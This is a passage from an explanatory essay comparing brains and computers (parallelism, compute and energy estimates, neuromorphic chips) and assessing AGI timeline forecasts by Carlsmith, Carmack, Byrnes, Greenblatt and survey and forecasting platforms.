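Even if growth is necessary, it might not require much new science. *FlowGenesis* (2026) adds and removes neurons during training according to changes in their activity. Another system from the same year does so according to how much the weights have been changing. The technique is therefore already known, but researchers haven't found a rule for when a large network should add or remove neurons so that it keeps learning for years without losing what it has learned.

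## Does it matter that brains work in parallel?

Brains and computers also organise their work differently. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and electronic switches are about a million times faster. But the brain's 86 billion neurons can all work at once, and each stores what it has learned in its own synapses. A conventional computer keeps its numbers in a separate memory and has to fetch them before it can do any arithmetic. In systems based on graphics processors (GPUs), moving data takes most of the energy, according to TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?*

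Working in parallel affects how long a brain takes to compute something and how much energy it uses. It doesn't let the brain compute anything that a serial machine, which does one thing at a time, could not. So parallelism alone doesn't justify some people's conclusion that computers are the wrong kind of machine for intelligence.

### A hundred steps

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that slow neurons restrict the kind of algorithm a brain can run. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, restated the argument. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. If each neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to receive signals and send its own, the brain has time for only

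0.5 s ÷ 0.005 s = 100 steps

in a row. The best AI programs of 1987 needed millions of steps for such tasks and were far less general.

The argument limits how many steps the brain can take in sequence, not how much work it does at each step. If a brain recognised a face by comparing it with a million stored patterns one at a time, at 5 milliseconds each, it would take 83 minutes. If a million groups of neurons each made one comparison at the same time, the comparisons would take 5 milliseconds in total, and finding the best match would take about 20 rounds of pairwise knockouts. The brain's algorithms for fast tasks therefore have to do many operations in parallel and few in sequence.

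The same reasoning implies a limit on how much information neurons can send each other. Feldman and colleagues estimated that one neuron can send another only a few bits in the available time, so it can't send a full description of a picture. Most of the knowledge has to be in the connections. The brain also has too few neurons for some very wide algorithms. An eye sends about a million fibres to the brain, and with a million points, having a separate neuron for each line between two points would require 500 billion neurons.

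One of their examples is the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see with either of two corners in front. Their network for it has 26 units and 138 links. The units represent features such as "this corner is nearer than that one". Units for compatible features strengthen each other, and units for incompatible features weaken each other. When the units for one interpretation become more active than those for the other, the network settles on all of that interpretation's features together, without a central program checking them one by one.

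Large neural networks similarly run their layers in sequence, while the units within each layer can work in parallel. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 126. Each layer includes several operations in sequence, so the total is a few hundred steps. The match with the brain is loose, since 5 milliseconds is a rough figure and signals in the brain also travel in loops. Still, the hundred-step argument, which was a strong objection to the AI programs of 1987, doesn't apply to today's networks.

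The brain's parallelism doesn't limit slower thinking either. Ten minutes of thought allows 120,000 sequential steps. A reasoning model with 100 layers also goes through 120,000 layers one after another when it writes 1,200 tokens, because each token depends on the earlier ones. Brains and reasoning models can both build a long chain of reasoning by repeating a fairly shallow process.

### Taking turns

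A serial computer can imitate a parallel network by updating its units one at a time:

1. Write down the current activity of every unit in list A.
2. Work out the first unit's new activity from list A, and write it in list B.
3. Do the same for every other unit, always reading from list A.
4. When list B is complete, copy it into list A and start the next step.

The second list prevents mistakes. Suppose two units each copy the other, and they start at 1 and 0. If they act simultaneously, they become 0 and 1. With a single list, the first unit would change to 0 and the second would then copy that 0, leaving both at 0. With two lists, the serial computer gets exactly the same result as the parallel network.

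Neurons aren't synchronized by a clock, and they behave partly at random. A simulation can handle this with very short time steps and random numbers. It also doesn't need unlimited precision, because neurons are noisy. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites an estimate that a neuron's voltage carries only 6 or 7 bits of usable detail. All this assumes that a computer can simulate the brain's physical processes. Most scientists accept that, but a few, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, dispute it for reasons unrelated to parallelism.

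A serial processor can be extremely slow at imitating a parallel one. Feldman and colleagues' simulator made a separate function call for every unit and every link, or 164 calls per step for the Necker cube. For a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, a serial processor that handled one synapse per nanosecond would take 28 hours per step, and 116 days for the hundred steps in half a second of thought. If it skipped every synapse that wasn't carrying a signal, and each synapse carried about one signal a second, it would still need 14 hours for that half second and two million years for twenty years of experience.

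That delay might be acceptable for a single mathematical proof, but not for a robot that must catch a falling cup, or for a system that needs years of experience before it is useful. If engineers had only serial processors, they could not build anything that worked like a brain at a useful speed. But AI chips contain thousands of arithmetic units that work at the same time, and neural networks became practical largely because researchers moved them onto such chips. Parallel hardware is therefore one of the known parts.

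Brains are at a disadvantage when each step depends on the result of the one before, because extra neurons can't shorten the sequence. A processor can do a billion such steps in about a second, while a brain taking 5 milliseconds per step would need 58 days.

### How much does one brain compute?

The simplest estimate counts signals arriving at synapses. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron, which a computer can represent with one addition:

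10¹⁴ synapses × 1 signal per second × 1 operation = 10¹⁴ operations per second

Carlsmith, whose work Cotra used for her forecast, allowed for uncertainty in all three numbers. He took 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 signal per second, and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal:

low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

high end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

An average of one signal per second is plausible because firing uses a lot of energy, even though some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second. Carlsmith cites Peter Lennie's calculation that an average of 1.8 signals per second from each neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

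A simulation also has to compute when each neuron fires, and the amount of computation this takes depends on how much detail matters. An integrate-and-fire model adds up the inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. The Hodgkin–Huxley model simulates the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane. The table multiplies the computation each model needs per neuron by 100 billion neurons.

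| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5,000 to 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network trained to imitate one detailed neuron | 20 billion | about 2 × 10²¹ |

The last row comes from work on dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its signals. The simplest estimate leaves out the complicated ways a branch can combine signals before passing them on. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. Accurate predictions required seven layers. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

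Carlsmith doesn't treat this as strong evidence that a brain does 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. A smaller network might work as well, and a system can be hard to predict without doing useful computation, as with a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't do a supercomputer's work.

Dendrites may add very little computation. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one more complicated operation that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own 10-FLOP operation before the cell body combines the results in the same way, the total rises only to 1,120. However, this comparison assumes that the computer processes every input at every time step, while the estimate of 10¹⁴ counts only the moments when signals arrive. If a computer also had to update a hundred or a thousand branches per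 neuron every millisecond, the total could rise by a factor of 100 or more.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match what a brain can do, and he puts the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent. He stresses that neuroscientists don't agree on this. He also assumes the right software, which may be very hard to write, and a different design might need much less computing power.

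One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision often used for training. That is 20 times the simplest estimate for the brain, and a fiftieth of the top of Carlsmith's range. By his best guess, a single chip can do as much arithmetic as a brain.

But a single chip can't store as much as a brain. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100 terabytes, and a Blackwell chip has less than 200 gigabytes of fast memory, so it would take more than 500 chips just to store the connection strengths. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation in the 2000s, didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapses, so his program recomputed the connections at every time step. An AGI may not need one number for every human synapse, but if it does, memory will be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic.

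### Twenty watts for twenty years

A brain that runs on 20 watts from birth to the age of twenty uses

20 W × 20 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 3,500 kilowatt-hours

Companies rarely publish the energy they use to train their leading models, but some report how long their chips ran. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, for 30.84 million GPU-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, roughly what 6,200 human brains use in twenty years. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million GPU-hours for its V3 model later that year. At the same rating, that is about 2 million kilowatt-hours, or what 560 brains use in twenty years. Both energy figures leave out cooling, the rest of the computers and most of the failed experiments.

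The comparison is unfair to the models in one way, because it leaves out what a child's brain inherits from evolution. Copying a trained model also spreads its training energy over many users. If a million people use copies of the Llama model, its training took 22 kilowatt-hours per person.

Running the copies takes energy too. A Blackwell chip draws roughly 1,000 watts, according to *Živčne procesne enote*, an article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, so it uses as much energy in 72 seconds as a brain does in an hour. A model that occupied eight chips would have to finish an hour of human work in nine seconds to match the brain's efficiency. It could take longer and still match the brain if it served many users at once, as most models do.

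This kind of efficiency matters less to engineers than it did to evolution. Eight chips use 400 times as much power as a brain, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour their electricity costs 80 cents an hour. AGI therefore doesn't have to match the brain's efficiency to be affordable. Efficiency would matter much more if a brain needed 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second and AGI needed the same. AGI would then need about a million Blackwell chips, which would draw a gigawatt.

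### Chips that copy the brain's layout

*Neuromorphic* chips imitate the brain's organisation more closely. They place memory beside the circuits that use it, and most communicate through brief signals called spikes, as neurons do. A circuit that receives no spikes does almost no work, so these chips save the most energy when little is happening. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the vision chip Speck typically uses 0.7 to 15 milliwatts.

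The largest systems are still far smaller than a human brain. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Intel's Loihi 2 chip supports up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point system, which Sandia National Laboratories received in 2024, combines 1,152 of these chips and has 1.15 billion neurons. Reaching 10¹⁴ synapses would take more than 700 Hala Points.

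*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Sandia simulated a whole insect brain on such chips. They started from a wiring map of an adult fruit fly with 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They merged synapses that joined the same pair of neurons, which left 15 million connections, and fitted the network onto 12 chips. To test it, they stimulated about 20 neurons that detect sugar. A few hundred other neurons responded, at firing rates statistically similar to those in conventional simulations, and the chips were orders of magnitude faster.

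The main difficulty was the irregular wiring of the fly's brain. Most of its neurons have a modest number of connections, but one receives 10,356. IBM's earlier TrueNorth chip allowed only 256 inputs per neuron. The simulation needed 12 Loihi 2 chips, though it used only about 1 per cent of their nominal capacity for neurons and synapses, so simulating a real brain may take many more chips than its neuron count suggests.

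This simulation shows that neuromorphic chips can run a real brain's wiring efficiently, but not how the fly thinks or learns, because Wang and colleagues used very simple neurons and kept all connection strengths fixed.

Language models have also run on Loihi 2. In one project, each weight could have only three values, which lets a chip replace most multiplications with additions and subtractions. According to *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, this setup used as little as a tenth of the energy of GPUs designed for small devices and ran up to four times as fast. *SpikeMLLM* (2026) describes a spiking language model with about 1.5 billion parameters that ran on a reprogrammable chip with nearly 20 times the energy efficiency of a GPU.

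These savings are useful, but they come from small models, and Loihi 2 was not compared with the chips used in large data centres. The savings may also be due as much to simpler weights as to brain-like hardware. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026), which presents a rival neuromorphic design, says that demonstrations still lag behind mainstream AI. TechTarget's article says neuromorphic chips are unlikely to replace GPUs in data centres.

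Mainstream AI has meanwhile adopted one of the brain's efficiencies on ordinary chips. A *mixture-of-experts* model activates only some parts of its network for each token, much as only some neurons fire at any moment. None of the neuromorphic projects has shown an ability that ordinary chips lack. This is expected from the argument about taking turns, since any program that runs on a neuromorphic chip can also run on a GPU, though perhaps more slowly and at greater cost.

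## What does the argument imply about when AGI arrives?

When AGI arrives depends on when somebody finds the right program, as well as on hardware. The combination claim and the short-program claim don't imply a date for that discovery. Even if the program is only ten thousand lines of code made of familiar parts, somebody could find it next year or in 2150.

### A model with two unknowns

Suppose that n ingredients are missing and that researchers have to find them one after another. Each takes τ years on average, with the same chance of turning up in any month until somebody finds it, and AGI arrives with the last one. The chance that this happens within t years is

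P = 1 − e^(−t/τ) × [1 + t/τ + (t/τ)²/2! + … + (t/τ)ⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!]

With one missing ingredient, the term in brackets equals 1, and P reaches 50 per cent at t = τ × ln 2, which is about 1.4 years if τ is two years. With six missing ingredients and the same τ, it takes about 11 years.

| Missing ingredients | Median wait, one every 2 years | Middle 80% of outcomes | Median wait, one every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
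| 1 | 1.4 years | 0.2 to 4.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 5.3 years | 2.2 to 10.6 years | 13 years |
| 6 | 11 years | 6.3 to 18.5 years | 28 years |
| 20 | 39 years | 29 to 52 years | 98 years |

The forecast depends entirely on the number of ingredients and how quickly researchers discover them, and neither can be determined from the brain or the genome. The genome limits how much code the brain's design takes up, but 39 megabytes could hold one detailed learning algorithm or a thousand separate rules of the kind Marblestone suspects.

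The history of AI is not a much better guide to the rate of discovery, because the estimate depends on which advances count. The transformer (2017) and reasoning models (2024) are seven years apart, which gives a median wait of 40 years for six more discoveries. If the 2022 correction to the rule for dividing computation between model size and data also counts, the average gap is three and a half years and the median wait is 20 years.

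If separate teams could look for all six ingredients at once instead of one after another, and each ingredient still took two years on average to find, the median wait would fall from 11 years to 4.4.

A median can mislead when the number of missing ingredients is uncertain. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that one or six are missing, and expects them to be found at a rate of one every two years. Their median for AGI is about 5.5 years, but they should give only a 12 per cent chance that it arrives four to seven years from now. It will probably come sooner than that if one ingredient is missing and later if six are.

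### Carmack's dates

In August 2022, Carmack said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he saw a 55 to 60 per cent chance of "signs of life" of AGI in 2030, up from his estimate of 50 per cent a couple of years earlier. His example was a system that learns like a toddler with a learning disability who can still be taught. He thought success from there would be "a done deal", because engineers could try different lessons on copies of the system and go back to a saved version whenever a lesson failed.

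By February 2023, Carmack had settled on a 60 per cent chance of "signs of life" by 2030 and added a 95 per cent chance by 2050. He told Dallas Innovates that this meant a being most people would recognise as intelligent, conscious and roughly on a human level, though not necessarily one with much effect on the economy. That is a higher standard than the toddler, but neither matches the usual definition of AGI. TweakTown's *John Carmack reckons we'll see an artificial general intelligence fully realized* misses this distinction and gives 2030 as the date for AGI itself.

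Carmack's 2023 figures can be compared with the model, since he also thought about half a dozen insights were missing. A 60 per cent chance of finding six by the end of 2030 requires one about every 15 months. At that rate, the chance of not having found all six by 2050 would be less than one in ten thousand, but Carmack leaves a 5 per cent chance that AGI won't have arrived by then. Most of that 5 per cent must therefore reflect doubt about the number of insights, the rate, or whether the work will continue.

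At a rate of one discovery every 15 months, researchers should have found about three of the six by October 2026. Training models to reason is a good candidate for one, but it is hard to name two more that everybody would accept. This is weak evidence against his rate, because even at that rate researchers would have made one discovery or none about a fifth of the time.

His company, Keen Technologies, started with $20 million. When Sutton joined in September 2023, the two men aimed for a genuine AI prototype by 2030, including "establishing, advancing, and documenting AGI signs of life", as Dallas Innovates reported. The company's main public result since then is a robot that plays video games. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), which Sutton and Carmack co-wrote, describes how it works. A camera watches the game on a screen, a desktop computer chooses one of 18 actions,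 and motors move a real joystick.

According to *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), Amii's description of a talk by Carmack, he thinks AI researchers have become too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations, in which the game waits for the program to choose a move. A real game continues while the program decides, so a robot playing it has to cope with delays in its camera and motors.

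Carmack seems to have become more interested in physical machines. In 2022, he told Fridman that working in real time with physical objects was "an enormous handicap", and that he would almost write off anyone who thought AGI needed a body. Using the robot doesn't commit him to thinking that AGI needs a body, since he can use it just to expose problems that simulations hide. Javed and colleagues present it as equipment for studying learning algorithms. The robot is not itself a missing insight, though it may help somebody find one. Sutton left the company a month before the conference where the paper was due to appear.

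### A brain in a basement

Byrnes (2025) also starts from the small genome and the uniform cortex, but he expects a much more sudden result. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that intelligence has an undiscovered "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. His evidence is that humans invented farming, computers and rockets with one brain design, which has hardly changed since the split from chimpanzees and didn't evolve further for those tasks. He thinks companies make up for the missing core with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

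Byrnes guesses that a human-level system built on the right algorithm could be trained on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at an ideal 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could do that in 23 days. Carlsmith's best guess is that a brain does about thirty times as much computation in its first twenty years. For Byrnes to be right, either the brain must do less computation than Carlsmith estimates, or the algorithm must learn with less computation than a brain uses.

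He expects the last stage to be very short. Once the new method does anything impressive, he thinks superhuman ability could follow within about two years, after 0 to 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, researchers and AI systems put in millions of person-years to make the same progress.

This difference comes from how the two kinds of system learn. A language model becomes useful early by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go only by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks any obstacle to superhuman ability would already have stopped such a system from becoming impressive.

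His date is much less precise than the rest of the argument. He says "probably 5 to 25 years", or about 2030 to 2050, and adds "who knows". He supports the early end by pointing out that going from the first large language models to GPT-4 took only about five years. For the late end, he compares the missing core to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which could be short and elegant, but which no one has found despite a million-dollar prize. He admits that people rarely overlook a very profitable invention for long, although they took surprisingly long to put wheels on suitcases.

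Carmack, by contrast, expects warning signs. He doesn't believe in a fast takeoff because he expects machines to behave like animals first and then improve smoothly through the range of intelligence seen in brains. We can't tell from the size of the genome which man is right, since a short program might improve gradually or start working all at once.

### How wide is the human range?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied in the comments below the essay. He accepts that a much better method may exist, but expects a weaker version of it to come first. Researchers could combine that version with language models and run it on far more hardware. He thinks somebody will use a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superhuman system on a gaming card.

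He also denies that a simple core means rapid progress. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but it took years of research to make them as good as they are.

Greenblatt also objects that human ability covers a wide range. Chess and Go programs took many years to progress from playing decently to surpassing the champions. He places a skilled player about 2 standard deviations above the median, and a program 3 standard deviations better than the best human at about 7.5. He estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations with each tenfold increase in computation, so it would need roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from the skilled player's level to the superhuman one.

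For AI systems at the level of top human experts, he expects a slower gain of about 1.2 per tenfold increase. Crossing the same 5.5 standard deviations would then take

10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times as much computation

The length of this delay depends on how much compute the first human-level version needs. If it ran on one gaming card, its owner could rent thousands of much faster chips and get most of the 38,000-fold increase almost at once. If it already filled a large data centre, the owner would have to wait for more chips or better algorithms. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Alexander reported, the full increase would take about four and a half years. Greenblatt and Byrnes therefore disagree mostly about how efficient the first working version will be, which nobody can measure before it exists.

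Another commenter argued that a half-finished copy of the brain should already do something, because evolution built the brain in small useful steps. Byrnes answered that such a copy might do only what language models can already do, in which case hardly anyone would notice it. He thinks companies already use most of the brain's other tricks and lack only the cortex's algorithm.

Byrnes's view that language models will never reach AGI is the part of his argument now being tested. In early 2026, he conceded that they could do more than he would have guessed, but he still expected them to struggle with work unlike anything in their training data. One of his tests for AGI is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

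### Would a new paradigm take long to find?

In 2026, Scott Alexander argued that AGI need not arrive late even if it requires a new paradigm, which people often treat as a reason to expect a delay. While larger versions of existing systems keep improving, companies have little reason to have most of their researchers look for a new paradigm. If the improvement stops, they can all start looking at once, with far more people and chips than earlier generations of researchers had.

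In the model, this means the rate of discovery could rise just when it matters. If the rate tripled, the median wait for six ingredients would fall from 11 years to just under 4. This is a good objection to assuming that discovery will continue at its old rate.

But more money doesn't speed up every kind of search. If each idea makes sense only after somebody has found the one before it, ten teams may spend most of their time duplicating each other's work. Nobody knows, for instance, how much sooner a few billion dollars would produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is Byrnes's example. If Alexander is right, AGI could arrive soon even if it needs a new paradigm, but we still wouldn't know how many ideas are missing.

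### Too many ideas to find soon

Some AI safety researchers argue from the brain's design that AGI will take longer. They accept that the relevant part of that design is much simpler than a whole organism, but they think evolution built many ideas about learning and thinking into it that AI doesn't have. Children at play, for example, explore in far more varied ways than a program that plays a game against a copy of itself. In the model, this means that n, the number of missing ingredients, is large. If 20 ingredients are missing and one is found every two years on average, the chance of AGI within ten years is about one in three million.

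One argument compares building AGI with making life. The biologist Craig Venter's team built a bacterium's genome from chemicals, but copied most of the sequence from an existing species. Designing a living thing without copying any DNA would be far harder. On this view, AI developers face the harder kind of task, because nobody can read the algorithms in a brain and copy them.

The obvious reply is that AI developers don't have to design everything, because training creates structure that they don't understand. AlphaZero and language models both became far more capable than anyone would expect from what people understand about how they work. People who expect AGI to take longer answer that text shows the results of thinking but very little of how thinking works. They compare learning from text to working out how a metal-casting machine works from changes in the price of metal.

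Other critics reply that evolution at least proves AGI is feasible. Some also argue that there can be only so many really difficult obstacles, since a process as crude as evolution got past them all.

The brain proves that AGI is feasible, but it doesn't limit the number of obstacles, because intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. The proof of feasibility was just as good in 1970, when AGI was more than fifty years away, so it can't show that AGI is close now unless something else has changed.

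Language models are such a change. They suggest that engineers can get past some obstacles without evolution's methods, which should count in favour of earlier dates. How much depends on whether the obstacles engineers have passed were the easy ones. The researcher who made the comparison with artificial life thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in 2037 than in 2027, partly because the success of language models has drawn people away from looking for basic ideas. But he doesn't rule out an early date, because one more idea about how to connect the existing ones might be enough.

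### What general forecasts rely on

Most published forecasts start from other evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the main methods as expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenarios. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and people checked and revised it. It found that forecasts from all the quantitative methods had moved earlier over the past five years, and that forecasts from markets and computing models mostly fell in the 2030s.

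Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. The wording of a question can shift the answer by another 10 to 15 years.

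The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about AGI in April and May 2026. It defines AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, or 2047 according to forecasters with excellent records. Half of 80 per cent gives a chance of very roughly 40 per cent by 2050. The institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

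Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has much earlier dates for looser definitions of AGI. Its "weakly general" system has to pass a fixed list of tests, including an old Atari game. Its harder question also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Carmack, 2023 | Signs of life of AGI | 60% by 2030, 95% by 2050 |
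| Byrnes, 2025 | Superhuman AI from a new method | Probably 2030 to 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
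| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |

The Metaculus dates and the institute's 2050 differ partly because they rest on different definitions of AGI. A system could pass a fixed list of tests long before it outdid strong professionals in every office job. But Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data. They also warn that few forecasts of this kind have reached their target dates, so nobody can say which method is well calibrated.

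None of these general forecasts bases its date on the history of life. The AI Futures Project relies heavily on the length of tasks that AI can complete, which it estimated in April 2026 was doubling about every four months. A survey or a Metaculus median combines many people's judgements. Some of those people may well have considered evolution, but the published number doesn't separate it from their other reasons. Models like Cotra's include evolution explicitly, but even there it has little effect on the date.
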